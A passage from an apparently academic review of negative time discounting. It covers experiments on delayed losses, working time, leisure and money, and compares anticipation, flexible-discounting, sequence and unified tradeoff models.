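Yeh, Myerson and colleagues (2020), in *Choice patterns reveal qualitative individual differences*, gave the same kinds of questionnaire to a large online sample and added one about losses that might not happen. Again, almost everyone discounted gains positively. About 15 percent showed negative discounting for delayed losses, uncertain losses or both, so at most about 15 percent showed it for delayed losses.

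Yeh and colleagues tested whether a low share like this could be the tail of a single group whose rates vary around a positive average. They used a mixture model, which estimates whether several groups with different patterns fit the answers better than one, and the results supported separate groups of negative discounters.

Yeh and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments on losses disagreed because their samples contained different shares of people with negative discount rates. Suppose everyone has a rate of either 10 or −10 percent. If 15 percent of a sample have the negative rate, the average is 7 percent. If 40 percent do, the average is 2 percent, although nobody in the sample has a rate near 2 percent.

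### Extra work and time off

Abdellaoui, Gutierrez and Kemel (2018), in *Temporal discounting of gains and losses of time*, studied working time because people cannot store it as they can money. They asked 101 students at a French business school to consider a contract for two four-hour sessions as a research assistant, editing a bibliography, for a fixed 400 euros. The students then chose between changes to the length of the sessions. Shortening a session was a gain of time, and lengthening one was a loss.

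The lists of choices allowed negative rates for both. For example, students could agree to work up to three extra hours now to avoid two extra hours in six months. Some students had a 5 percent chance that one of their choices would be carried out, but this did not affect their answers. Abdellaoui and colleagues recruited only students who would still be studying a year later, so that a change of job or timetable would not make the later session more or less convenient.

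| | Negative rate for gained time | Positive rate for gained time |
|---|---|---|
| Negative rate for lost time | 19 | 36 |
| Positive rate for lost time | 1 | 45 |

Of the students, 55 preferred to do extra work sooner and 20 preferred to have time off later. Counting their choices directly, without a fitted model, gives 57 and 17. Many of the 55 may have had rates close to zero, though, because the median rate that Abdellaoui and colleagues estimated for lost time was slightly positive (0.09, compared with 0.53 for gained time and 0.34 for money).

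The 36 students in the top right cell wanted both extra work and time off now. These wishes conflict when adding work and removing it leave the same sessions to schedule. Abdellaoui and colleagues give the example of a seminar with one two-hour session and one three-hour session. People like these 36 put the short session first if the plan was for two three-hour sessions and they can save an hour, but put the long session first if the plan was for two two-hour sessions and they must add an hour. No single set of weights for future hours of work can explain both choices.

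The 19 students with negative rates for both make up about a fifth of the class. They would put the long session first under either description, so they are more likely to have a general preference for early work and late leisure.

In *Estimating Time Preferences for Leisure*, Bigoni, Dragone and colleagues (2021) found the same preference more often in a laboratory in Montpellier. Participants agreed to come back after three and six weeks for sessions of up to 90 minutes, spent mostly waiting in a cubicle without electronic devices. At the first visit, they divided leisure time (permission to leave early) between the two later visits, and also divided a few euros between the same dates.

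Bigoni and colleagues used menus in which people could also choose the reverse of every division of time off between the second and third visits. Anyone who could have 20 minutes off at the second visit and 10 at the third could also have 10 and then 20. A person who chose 10 and then 20 had a negative discount rate by the researchers' definition, whatever the shape of their utility. In some menus, an even split gave less time off in total, which discouraged people from choosing it.

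| | Negative | Even split | Positive | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 43% | 15% | 25% | 17% |
| Money | 25% | 4% | 59% | 12% |

The result for leisure has other possible explanations. Everyone made the second visit in mid-November and the third in early December, when an hour may have been worth more to students, for example because of upcoming exams. Participants may also have wanted the final session to be short, as people do when they choose an improving sequence.

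### Money that people would rather have later

A quarter of participants in Montpellier had negative discount rates for money. None of the 101 business students did, but their choice lists for money did not allow it. Abdellaoui and colleagues had left out negative answers because nobody in a pilot test had wanted to wait for an equal sum.

The figure from Montpellier probably overstates the strength of the preference. Because of the mirror images, people could move money to the later visit without losing any of it, so nobody had to accept 95 euros later in place of 100 now. The delay was only three weeks, and someone who slightly preferred to go home with more cash on the last day would count as a negative discounter.

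Palenik also tested whether and when people would prefer to receive money later. The participants were Indian workers on an online platform, who earned 10 cents for a questionnaire about imaginary situations. In one experiment, 36 people imagined earning 2,000 dollars and being owed a tax refund, which they could have now or later. The table shows how many chose to wait for the same sum.

| Expected income | $100, in 3 months | $100, in a year | $2,000, in 3 months | $2,000, in a year |
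|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 19% | 8% | 11% | 6% |
| Falls by 20 percent | 36% | 33% | 33% | 39% |
| Falls to zero | 47% | 44% | 56% | 56% |

Someone who expects to be poor next year has a good reason to want money then, but they could also take the refund now and save it. Palenik explains the choice to wait with a theory by Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler, in which it takes effort for people not to spend money they have. They avoid this effort if the refund arrives when their salary stops. When Palenik asked informally why they had waited, respondents often said they did not need extra money at the moment.

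On this account, the people who wait are using the late refund to save, which does not require negative pure time preference.

In another experiment, 82 people imagined being retired and choosing between 12,000 dollars from the government now and the same sum in a year. They chose to wait in 26 percent of cases when they imagined having no savings, and in 54 percent when they imagined having a million dollars in savings. Palenik again points to self-control, but indifference is a simpler explanation. The date of such a payment hardly matters to a millionaire, and people who do not care about the date will choose the later one about half of the time.

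Because the two sums were always equal, these questions cannot distinguish a negative rate from a rate of zero. Palenik treats the choice to wait as a sign of a negative rate, since fewer than 2 percent of answers were "don't know" when the questionnaire offered that option. But people who do not care about the date may still pick one. Many respondents were also careless. Palenik removed 24 of the original 60 from the refund experiment, mostly for failing an attention check.

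The experiment on refunds shows more clearly that the same people chose differently depending on the income they expected. Between 6 and 19 percent waited when they expected a steady income, and about half did when they expected none. A negative rate for money gains therefore seems to depend heavily on circumstances. Palenik notes that earlier researchers had found such rates in only a few percent of people in ordinary circumstances.

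### Real losses of a few dollars

Fan and colleagues ran three experiments in which students at a Chinese university had to pay real money, unlike participants in the experiments on tax bills. At the end of each session, the computer picked one of the student's answers at random, and the student had to pay the sum on the date that answer specified. To cover the loss, the experimenters added the same amount to the student's fee, which they paid on a random day within a week. In the first experiment, students paid an average of 28.6 yuan, or about four US dollars, after 48 days.

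Students scheduled the payment in a phone app before they left, so fear of forgetting was not a reason to pay early.

In the first experiment, a computer searched for three pairs of losses that each student found about equally bad. One search compared losing 28 yuan in 80 days with losing some other sum in 20 days. The computer raised the sooner loss each time the student chose it and lowered it each time they chose the later one, until the two losses seemed about equally bad to the student. A student who found losing 35 yuan in 20 days as bad as losing 28 yuan in 80 days had a negative discount rate. Another search varied a date instead of a sum.

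If the two sums came out nearly equal, the computer offered 28 yuan on both dates. It then recorded the sooner loss as 27 yuan for students who put the payment off and 29 yuan for those who brought it forward, so no pair could have a rate of exactly zero. The negative rate closest to zero was about −19 percent a year, for 29 yuan in 20 days against 28 in 80.

Fan and colleagues kept the data from 98 students, with three pairs per student. Of the 294 pairs, 61.2 percent implied a positive discount rate and 38.8 percent a negative one. Forty-two students had positive rates on all three pairs, 19 had negative rates on all three, and 37 had some of each.

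### Whether the negative answers are noise

The negative pairs could be only mistakes by people who do not care about the date or who answer carelessly. If so, the sign of one pair should be only weakly related to the sign of the next. Fan and colleagues do not test this, but their counts are enough for a simple test.

If each pair had a 38.8 percent chance of being negative, whoever the student was, the chance of three negative pairs would be 0.388³, or 5.8 percent, which is about 6 of the 98 students. If everyone's true rate were zero, so that each sign was like a coin toss, the chance would be one in eight, or about 12 students.

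| | All three positive | Mixed | All three negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 42 | 37 | 19 |
| Expected if signs are independent draws at 38.8 percent | 22 | 70 | 6 |
| Expected if every true rate is zero | 12 | 74 | 12 |

Neither assumption fits. Coin tosses would produce 19 or more about one time in thirty, so the difference between 19 and 12 is not decisive by itself. But coin tosses would also make about three quarters of the students mixed, and only 37 were.

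A stronger version of the sceptic's argument is that many students have steady positive rates and the rest answer as if tossing a coin. Three tosses have eight possible outcomes, seven of which include at least one negative, and one of those seven is negative on all three. Coin tossing would therefore make about 8 of the 56 students with at least one negative pair negative on all three. The chance of getting 19 or more is below one in a thousand.

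Some of the 19 could still have answered at random. If all 37 mixed students did so, about 6 others probably did too and happened to give three negative pairs. That leaves about 13 of the 98 with a consistent wish to pay sooner. The mixed students do look indifferent as a group, since 54 of their pairs were positive and 57 were negative.

Consistent answers could also come from a consistent misunderstanding. Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024), in *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, gave about 7,000 people lists of choices involving gains, losses or both. In the group that chose only between losses, 189 people (roughly one in nine) seemed to mistake the losses for gains. Only 4 people misread the list of gains.

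Someone who reads "pay" as "receive" will choose to pay 105 dollars today rather than 100 in three months, which looks exactly like negative discounting in a single question. The other questions in the list reveal the misreading, because the same person will also choose to pay 100 dollars in three months rather than 25 today.

The search that Fan and colleagues describe in detail included such a check. Students first chose between losing 28 yuan in 80 days and losing 1 yuan in 20 days, then between the same 28-yuan loss and losing 49 yuan in 20 days. A student who mistook losses for gains would have chosen the 28-yuan loss and then the 49-yuan loss, and none did. Misreading therefore seems unlikely to explain the 19.

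These results show that some students wanted to pay sooner throughout one session, but not whether they would want this a month later or why they wanted it. A student who follows the rule "pay what you owe first" would give the same answers as one who dislikes waiting.

The second experiment is weaker evidence for a stable trait. In 180 matching tasks, each student wrote down the sooner loss that would be as bad as a given later one. Of the 99 students whose data Fan and colleagues kept, 37 gave only answers that implied a positive rate, 2 gave only answers that implied a negative one, and 60 gave both kinds. Only 5 of these 60 gave answers that mostly implied a negative rate.

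Giving 180 negative answers in a row is much harder than giving three. A student who gave a negative answer 98 percent of the time would have less than a 3 percent chance of giving 180 in a row. But even if we add the 5 students whose answers were mostly negative to the 2 whose answers always were, they make up only 7 percent of the class, compared with 19 percent in the first experiment. If negative discounting were a fixed trait, its frequency should not depend so much on whether people choose between losses or fill in an amount.

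The payment rule may have contributed to the difference. Suppose a student wrote that losing 25 yuan in 20 days was as bad as losing 30 yuan in 30 days. The computer then drew a whole number from 1 to 60. If the number was below 25, the student paid that many yuan in 20 days, and if it was above 25, they paid 30 yuan in 30 days. Students did best under this rule by answering honestly. If this student had written 20 instead of 25 and the computer had drawn 22, they would have had to pay 30 yuan later, although they would rather have paid 22 sooner. But a student who did not understand the rule might have written a low sum in the hope of paying less, and a low sum for the sooner loss looks like positive discounting.

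Fan and colleagues doubt that inattention caused the mixed answers, because they tested attention with extra questions and used real payments. They suggest that the direction of a person's discounting may depend on the sum and the delay. *The unified tradeoff model* (2024) adds a "time bias" to earlier theories, partly because some choices between money losses contradict those theories.

### How the sum and the delay change the rate

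In the first experiment, Fan and colleagues also used each student's three pairs to build 180 further choices. When they raised both losses by the same proportion, students became more likely to choose the smaller one. The smaller loss was the sooner one for students with a positive rate and the later one for those with a negative rate, so larger sums moved both groups' rates towards zero.

The same happened when Fan and colleagues moved both dates later by the same number of days. Abdellaoui and colleagues found a similar pattern for working time. Students with negative rates would accept extra work now to avoid a smaller loss of time in three months, but the difference between the two amounts shrank when both dates were at least three months away.

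If researchers combine the two groups, these opposite changes can cancel out. Fan and colleagues think this helps explain why some earlier experiments found the usual magnitude effect for losses, others found none, and Hardisty and colleagues found the reverse. The result would depend on how many negative discounters took part and whether the questions let them answer as they wished.

Negative rates may move towards zero as the sum grows because some people add a fixed amount regardless of the sum. Someone who always adds 2 yuan to make a payment earlier pays an extra 10 percent on a loss of 20 yuan but only 5 percent on a loss of 40. However, most students in the first experiment showed no reliable change in either direction.

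The third experiment tested the fixed bonus more directly by making the sooner loss immediate. Students wrote what loss today would be as bad as losing between 15 and 46 yuan up to 98 days later. If they get a fixed bonus for paying now, those with positive rates should discount large losses more than small ones. Of 72 students who gave consistently positive answers to some sets of questions, 12 reliably showed this pattern. Only 1 of 67 showed it in the first experiment and 1 of 90 in the second, where both losses lay in the future and no bonus for paying now could apply. Some people therefore seem to get such a bonus, but 29 students in the third experiment showed the usual magnitude effect instead.

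The bonus also cannot be the main source of negative rates in these experiments. If it were, negative answers should have been most common when students could pay at once. But 28 of the 86 students in the third experiment gave at least one negative answer, compared with 62 of the 99 in the second. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed. A student who would rather pay in 20 days than in 80 leaves with a debt either way. Fan and colleagues conclude that some people prefer to settle losses as early as they can, even when they cannot do so today.

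## What negative rates imply for models of time preference

Some people choose to make payments and undergo pain early so consistently that carelessness can't fully explain it, so a model of choice over time should be able to produce such choices. The simplest change to the standard model is to let an outcome's weight rise with delay. Other models keep positive discounting but change what people feel while they wait or how the events in a series combine. Still others drop the assumption that people discount at all. None of these models can produce all the main findings.

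| Finding | Anticipation | Discount function that can exceed 1 | Value of the whole series | Unified tradeoff model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose to have a single shock or payment sooner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| They pay small bills early and large ones late | No | No | No | Yes |
| Their wish to have something bad now grows with the delay | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| They want the French dinner sooner on its own, but last in a pair | No | No | Yes | No |

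### Positive discounting with anticipation

Loewenstein's model of anticipation keeps a positive ρ and adds the pleasure or displeasure of waiting. This can explain why people would want a shock sooner and a kiss later, and the brain scans and well-being surveys provide some evidence of dread that doesn't rely on people's choices. In the model, the value of a plan is still the sum of one term for each event.

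The tradeoff is that the model can no longer assume an event's utility arrives on the day of the event. Some of the utility of Friday's dinner arrives on Tuesday, so a record of what someone consumes each day no longer shows how well off they are that day.

The model cannot explain why people change their minds about the French dinner, because they can savour it equally with or without a Greek dinner on the calendar. It also fails for tax bills, because it has dread and the payment itself both grow in proportion to the utility at stake, which makes the best date for paying 10 dollars also the best date for paying 10,000.

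A model could assume that anything still pending causes a fixed amount of unpleasantness. This assumption would solve the problem with tax bills, and it fitted the choices about bone marrow injections better than proportional dread did. But the fixed unpleasantness would no longer be dread in the ordinary sense.

### Why choices alone cannot identify the cause

Even where the anticipation model fits, choices between single dated outcomes cannot show that it is right. Suppose that an event with utility u will happen after a delay t. Its discounted utility is u · e^(−ρt). If anticipation is proportional to u, the wait adds u · A(t), where A(t) is the total discounted anticipation per unit of utility. The value today is

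V = u · e^(−ρt) + u · A(t) = u · M(t), where M(t) = e^(−ρt) + A(t)

A person choosing between outcome x at delay s and outcome y at delay t takes x if u(x) · M(s) is larger than u(y) · M(t). A second person, who feels nothing while waiting but whose discount function D(t) equals M(t) at every delay, compares the same two numbers. The two people always make the same choice, so asking more questions of this kind does not help distinguish them.

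The next table describes four people who all value a dinner in a year at 1.10 times the same dinner today.

| Person | Weight of the dinner itself | Added by the wait | Total | Rate of pure time preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers utility sooner, savours a lot | 0.95 | +0.15 | 1.10 | 5.3% |
| Doesn't care when utility comes, savours a little | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.10 | 0% |
| Prefers utility later, feels nothing while waiting | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | −9.1% |
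| Strongly prefers utility later, finds waiting frustrating | 1.20 | −0.10 | 1.10 | −16.7% |

Using a series of events does not help distinguish proportional anticipation from a discount function above 1 if the events' values simply add up, because each event still has the weight M(t). Changing the size of the outcome does not help either. If someone pays small bills early and large ones late, no single M(t) fits, which counts equally against both explanations.

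To separate them, researchers have to change the anticipation without changing the date, for example by using outcomes that people do not know are coming. In the earlier numerical example of the anticipation model, a pleasure at a delay of 1.4 was worth 1.22 times an immediate one, with 0.87 coming from the event and 0.35 from savouring. If the pleasure is a surprise, only the 0.87 remains, so having it at once would be better. If the 1.22 instead comes from a discount function above 1, the surprise is still worth 1.22.

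People who choose a date for their own pain know it is coming, which makes it hard to separate dread from a negative discount rate. Experimenters could get around this by asking them to choose for someone else. Participants in the bone marrow study generally chose early pain for a distant acquaintance as well as for themselves. Experimenters could tell half of such a group that the acquaintance would learn of the injection only on the day. If people choose early pain to spare the acquaintance dread, this half should no longer prefer it. If the preference remained, a negative rate could explain it, but so could a habit of getting unpleasant things over with.

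Experimenters can also fix the date of an event and let people choose when to hear about it. If the news has no practical use, a negative discount rate gives people no reason to care when they hear it. If people feel pleasure or dread while they wait for an event, they should want good news early and bad news late. However, some people want all news early because they dislike uncertainty, so wanting good news early is weaker evidence of anticipation than wanting to put off bad news.

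Measuring feelings during the wait also helps, but showing that people feel dread is not enough to establish that pure time preference is positive. Researchers would have to show that the dread is large enough to account for the whole preference for early pain, which requires measuring dread and pain on the same scale.

### A discount function that can exceed 1

Researchers who only want to predict choices can fit a discount function of any shape to people's answers without settling what causes negative rates. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon (2013) took a step in this direction in *Sign-dependence in intertemporal choice* by estimating separate functions for gains and losses.

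Sixty-five students in Rotterdam answered questions about imaginary sums of up to 500 euros. Some questions combined two dates, such as 300 euros in a year plus 100 now, because choices between single sums cannot fully separate utility from discounting. With single sums, replacing every utility and every discount weight with its square root leaves all the predicted choices the same, so a weight of 0.81 cannot be distinguished from one of 0.9. This affects the size of a measured rate but not its sign, because a weight above 1, which means a negative rate, also has a square root above 1.

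Abdellaoui and colleagues tried eight discounting formulas, and all of them fit better with separate functions for gains and losses. With one formula, a generalised hyperbola, the estimated discount rate starts at about 18 percent a year for gains and 15 percent for losses, then falls faster for losses. The estimates imply a weight of 0.56 for a gain five years away and 0.71 for a loss at the same delay.

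The best fit came from separate versions of a function that Jane Ebert and Drazen Prelec proposed in 2007:

D(t) = e^(−(at)^b)

Here a sets how strongly the person discounts, and b sets how the discount rate changes with delay. The rate is constant if b is 1, falls if b is below 1, and rises if b is above 1. In a second experiment, with 50 students in Paris, some of whom received real money, 26 percent had a b above 1.

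Impatience can rise with delay without the discount rate ever being negative. If a is 0.1 and b is 2, the weights after one, two and three years are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.91. The person hardly discounts the first year and discounts later years more, but the weight always falls. Abdellaoui and colleagues required a and b to be positive, which keeps the function below 1 at every delay. Their results support treating gains and losses separately, but do not show whether either function should rise above 1.

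Removing the minus sign would allow negative rates. With a = 0.0025 and b = 0.5, the weight is 1.05 after one year and 1.11 after four, which gives a measured rate of −4.9 percent over one year and −2.5 percent a year over four. This resembles the choices about dental pain, where the preference for early pain grew more and more slowly with the delay. But the function still cannot describe the kiss, whose value rose and then fell as the delay increased. A function flexible enough to describe both would explain less, because it would fit more possible answers.

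Using separate discount functions for gains and losses also means abandoning the idea that a person has one attitude to time. Pure time preference is supposed to depend only on when utility occurs, not on whether an experimenter calls the outcome a gain or a loss. Separate functions can describe the French business students who wanted any extra work immediately and any time off immediately, but only if which of two work schedules is better depends on the original plan.

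### Plans that people keep postponing

If the weight on a future pleasure rises with delay and then falls, a person can end up postponing the pleasure repeatedly, as Loewenstein described, whether that pattern comes from savouring or from the discount function. For example, if a pleasure is always worth most three days ahead, a person will plan it on Monday for Thursday, then on Thursday move it to Sunday.

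The results for the kiss show how much a person can lose this way. Suppose someone's weights match the students' average answers, and they have a voucher for a kiss that is valid for ten years. They plan to use it in three days, when the kiss is worth 1.78 times an immediate one, but then keep postponing it until the voucher is about to expire. Judged from the first day, a kiss in ten years is worth only 0.64 times an immediate one, so they end up worse off than if they had used the voucher at once.

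Someone with a constant negative discount rate picks the last possible date, if there is one, and never wants to change it, because their ranking of any two dates stays the same as time passes. Repeated postponement therefore comes from weights that switch between rising and falling, not from a negative rate itself.

It can even happen when every weight falls with delay. In *Beyond Time Discounting*, Prelec and Loewenstein give the example of equipment that costs 40 and brings a benefit of 90 a year later. The buyer weights an outcome t years away by 1/(1 + t), so the weights from now to the third year are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

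| Purchase date | Cost today | Benefit today | Net value | Net value if weights halve every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| In one year | 20 | 30 | 10 | 2.5 |
| In two years | 13.3 | 22.5 | 9.2 | 1.25 |

Delaying the purchase by a year halves the weight of the cost but reduces the weight of the benefit by only a third, so the purchase looks twice as good. A buyer who repeats this calculation every year keeps waiting and never gets the equipment, although buying it immediately would be better than never buying it. If the weights halved every year, the buyer would buy at once.

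An observer who saw only the net values of 5 and 10 would calculate a rate of −50 percent for the purchase, although the buyer discounts both the cost and the benefit at positive rates. Prelec and Loewenstein expect this kind of delay with home improvements, repairs and non-urgent medical treatment. A wish to put off something worthwhile is therefore weak evidence of a negative rate when the cost comes before the benefit.

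### Giving up separability

A model has to value a series of dinners as a whole to explain why adding a Greek dinner changes the date people prefer for a French one. Loewenstein and Prelec's model does this with measures of improvement and spread. Neither anticipation nor a more flexible discount function explains the change.

Frederick and colleagues distinguish two assumptions that a model could drop to account for negative rates. The first is that what people consume in one period does not affect their well-being in another. Someone who ate Italian food yesterday may enjoy Thai food more tonight, so the order of meals can change the utility of each. The second is that only the discounted total of utility matters, so that a life of steady well-being is as good as one with sharp ups and downs and the same total. If a Greek dinner disappoints only when it follows a French one, dropping the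 first assumption is enough. If people value improvement for its own sake, the model must drop the second as well.

Separability also fails for sums of money, where one payment is unlikely to change how much people enjoy the next. Read and Scholten (2012), in *Tradeoffs Between Sequences*, asked 132 online workers to choose between 300 dollars today and 400 in 50 weeks, and 20 percent chose to wait. When both options also included 350 dollars in four weeks, 27 percent chose to wait. The extra payment is the same in both options, so it should not affect the choice. It is also halfway between the other two sums, so both series rise by 50 dollars and are equally uneven.

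Read and Scholten suggest that people treat a series as one total sum at an average delay. By their calculation, the choice becomes roughly 650 dollars in 2 weeks or 750 dollars in 28 weeks, so the extra 100 dollars seems to require a wait of 26 weeks instead of 50. The shift from 20 to 27 percent is only just statistically significant, but other experiments have had similar results. For example, people become more patient when the experimenter states explicitly that choosing 10 dollars today means getting 0 dollars in two months, and that choosing 30 dollars in two months means getting 0 today.

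These people still have positive rates, but the results make the usual method of inferring a rate less reliable. If a payment of zero can change a choice, the rate a researcher calculates from two sums depends on what else the person is thinking about.

To use a model that values whole series, a researcher has to know which events the person groups together, and the model does not specify this. It adds little for a single shock or a single fine, where it reduces to ordinary discounting. The standard model assumes that people fit every choice into one plan for their whole life, but Frederick and colleagues doubt that people can do this, since many have no such plan and would not recalculate one for every decision.

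### The unified tradeoff model

A more radical response is to stop assuming that people discount. In *The unified tradeoff model*, Marc Scholten, Daniel Walters, Craig Fox and Daniel Read propose that people compare two options directly, setting the difference in money against the difference in time. Someone choosing between a smaller gain x₁ at time t₁ and a larger gain x₂ at a later time t₂ waits if

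v(x₂) − v(x₁) > κ · [w(t₂) − w(t₁)]

The function v gives the value of a sum, and w measures how long a delay feels. An extra dollar matters less when the sums are large, and an extra month matters less when it is far away. The parameter κ (kappa) is the strength of time preference, which is always positive by assumption.

To allow for early payment, the researchers add a "time bias", a reaction to having to wait that does not depend on the length of the wait. They illustrate it with someone who learns that their favourite band will play in a year. The person first thinks "oh no, I have to wait!" and only then realises that the wait is a whole year. Time bias represents the first reaction as a fixed sum of money, c, that changes the size of the later outcome. A later gain counts as if it were smaller by c. A later loss counts as if it were larger by c for people who dislike having a payment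 ahead of them, and as if it were smaller for people who are glad that they don't have to pay yet.

A simplified version shows how the sign of the rate can change. Suppose that v is the logarithm of the sum, that a year's wait is worth a factor of 1.1, and that c is 5 dollars for someone who dislikes pending payments. The person then finds the two dates equally good or bad when

later gain = 1.1 × sooner gain + 5

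later loss = 1.1 × sooner loss − 5

| Sum today | Equally good gain in a year | Rate for gains | Equally bad loss in a year | Rate for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 35% | 17 | −15% |
| 100 | 115 | 15% | 105 | 5% |
| 500 | 555 | 11% | 545 | 9% |

The fixed bonus for paying now produces the same pattern in choices between today and a later date. The two accounts differ when both dates are in the future, because the bonus no longer applies but time bias still makes the later payment less attractive.

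The researchers tested this in two of their five online studies of British adults, all with imaginary money. People chose between payments today and in one year, or between payments in one year and in two years. The amounts were about 20, 100 and 500 pounds.

| Pattern of payments | Today or in one year (373 people) | In one year or two (736 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner for every size | 29% | 34% |
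| Sooner for smaller sums, later for larger ones | 24% | 21% |
| Later for every size | 42% | 40% |
| Any other pattern | 5% | 4% |

People chose to pay early at least as often when both dates were in the future as when they could pay now, which is evidence against a bonus that applies only to paying now. Careless answers cannot explain the second row, because in the first of these studies 90 people switched from paying sooner to paying later as the sums grew, and only 8 switched the other way. For gains, more than 95 percent wanted the money sooner, regardless of the sum.

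The model fits the results for people who always paid early less well. Under the model, their rates should move towards zero as the sums grow, but between two thirds and three quarters of them showed no change. Some may have chosen the sooner payment in every row, in which case the lists could not record a difference.

### Whether time preference is still positive

Since the model assumes that κ is positive, a result that looks negative always counts as time bias. The researchers recognised that someone could instead assume a negative time preference combined with a bias, and designed a study to compare the two assumptions. They asked 707 people when they would pay 100 pounds. In some questions the sooner date was today, and in others both dates were one to four years away.

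A year starting today feels longer than a year starting in three years, so time preference should have more influence when one date is today. If time preference is positive, people who switch between the sooner and later dates should postpone a payment due today but choose the sooner of two distant dates. If it is negative, they should do the opposite. Fifty-three people consistently followed the first pattern, and 14 followed the second, about as many as random answers would produce.

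This is evidence of positive time preference among those who switched, but they were a small part of the sample. The choices of the 175 people who generally paid sooner, whether or not one date was today, fit both versions equally well. Someone who is short of cash this month but dislikes debt would also pay "sooner, but not now".

The length of the wait made little difference. When the sooner date was today, between 63 and 66 percent chose to pay later, whether the later date was one year away or four. The model can fit this only if nearly all of the perceived delay falls within the first year. Like the fixed bonus, it cannot explain why Myerson and colleagues' debt-averse participants became more eager to pay immediately as the delay grew.

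Another study asked 713 people to choose between one payment of 400 pounds in two years and two payments of 200 pounds, in one year and in three. If d is the weight after one year and the rate is constant, the two payments count for d + d³ and the single one for 2d². The difference is

d + d³ − 2d² = d · (1 − d)²

which is positive unless d is 1. The two payments are therefore worse at any constant rate other than zero, positive or negative. Yet 80 percent of those who generally preferred to pay late chose them, as did 44 percent of those who preferred to pay early. With sums twice as large, the shares were 83 and 60 percent.

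In the model, the choices come from a wish to spread payments out, which works against early payers' dislike of a payment three years away. The choices may be a mistake, but at a rate of 5 percent, the two payments of 200 pounds cost only 43 pence more in today's money, and many people would pay that much for smaller instalments.

The model gives up more than the others, because an option no longer has a value of its own. In the simplified version, losing 20 dollars now is as bad as losing 17 in a year, which is as bad as losing 13.70 in two years. But time bias counts only once when the person compares today directly with two years from now. If the factor for a two-year wait is 1.21, losing 20 dollars now is as bad as losing 19.20 in two years. Someone who owes 13.70 in two years could agree to pay 17 in one year instead, then 20 today, then 19.20 in two years. Each exchange seems fair to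 them, but the debt due in two years has grown by 5.50 dollars.

Some people answer in this inconsistent way. In a study of 1,001 people, 68 preferred early payment in every comparison, and 82 percent of those 68 gave up less to pay early over three years than over the three single years combined. However, about half of the people with usable answers showed no inconsistency of this kind. The test of the model's predictions covered only 225 people.

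The model also fails to predict the best-known preference for having good things later. For a series, it adds up the outcomes and calculates an average delay, weighting each period by the value accumulated so far. If the French dinner has a value of 2 and the Greek one a value of 1, the average delay is (2 × 1 + 3 × 2)/5 = 1.6 months with the French dinner first and (1 × 1 + 3 × 2)/4 = 1.75 months with the Greek dinner first. The two orders are equally uneven, and the model assumes that everyone wants gains sooner, so it predicts that people will have the French dinner first. Its prediction about rising salaries is wrong in the same way, because it has a term for spreading outcomes but none for improvement.

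### What counts as time preference

Most findings of negative discount rates do not show a negative time preference under Frederick and colleagues' definition. They use "time preference" only for a preference for immediate utility over delayed utility, which excludes motives such as dread or an expected shortage of money.

The definition is clear but hard to apply, because researchers would have to subtract the effects of dread, risk, expected wealth and every other motive from the measured rate. They cannot measure the effect of dread from choices between single outcomes, so they cannot calculate the remainder either. An economist who assumes that the remainder is positive can always explain a negative rate by assuming enough dread.

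Other researchers doubt that a single quantity would be left. Prelec and Loewenstein point out that the same person may both smoke and save for retirement, and that purchases of household appliances imply rates from 5 to 300 percent, depending on the appliance. They compare measuring a person's discount rate to studying their taste in food by the first letter of what they like. Someone who likes apples and dislikes abalone would seem to have incoherent tastes, but only because the researcher described them poorly. Frederick and colleagues share some of this doubt. Although they define time preference narrowly, they attribute the wide spread of published rates partly to the assumption that one rate can represent many motives, and they ask whether time preference itself consists of several traits.

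A person's discount rates can vary across outcomes and still share a common component. If someone has a pure rate of 3 percent, dread could lower their measured rate for shocks to −5 percent while a shortage of cash raised their rate for money to 25 percent. But if the common component differs between people, those with a high rate for one kind of outcome should tend to have a high rate for others.

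In the Rotterdam experiment, students' discount rates for monetary gains and losses had a correlation of 0.70. This could come from a shared attitude to time, but also from a shared idea of the interest rate or a habit of answering similar questions in similar ways. The correlation nearly vanishes across different kinds of events. For example, the jurors' and students' timing of massages was almost unrelated to their timing of headaches. The evidence therefore favours several motives over one general rate, though it does not rule out a small common component.

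The distinction matters when someone applies a measured rate to a new case. Suppose people would accept 105 days of illness now to avoid 100 days next year, solely because they would dread the later illness. A health planner should not use this negative rate for an illness that strikes without warning, because nobody will spend the year dreading it. If people instead gave more weight to next year's suffering as such, the rate would apply to both kinds of illness.
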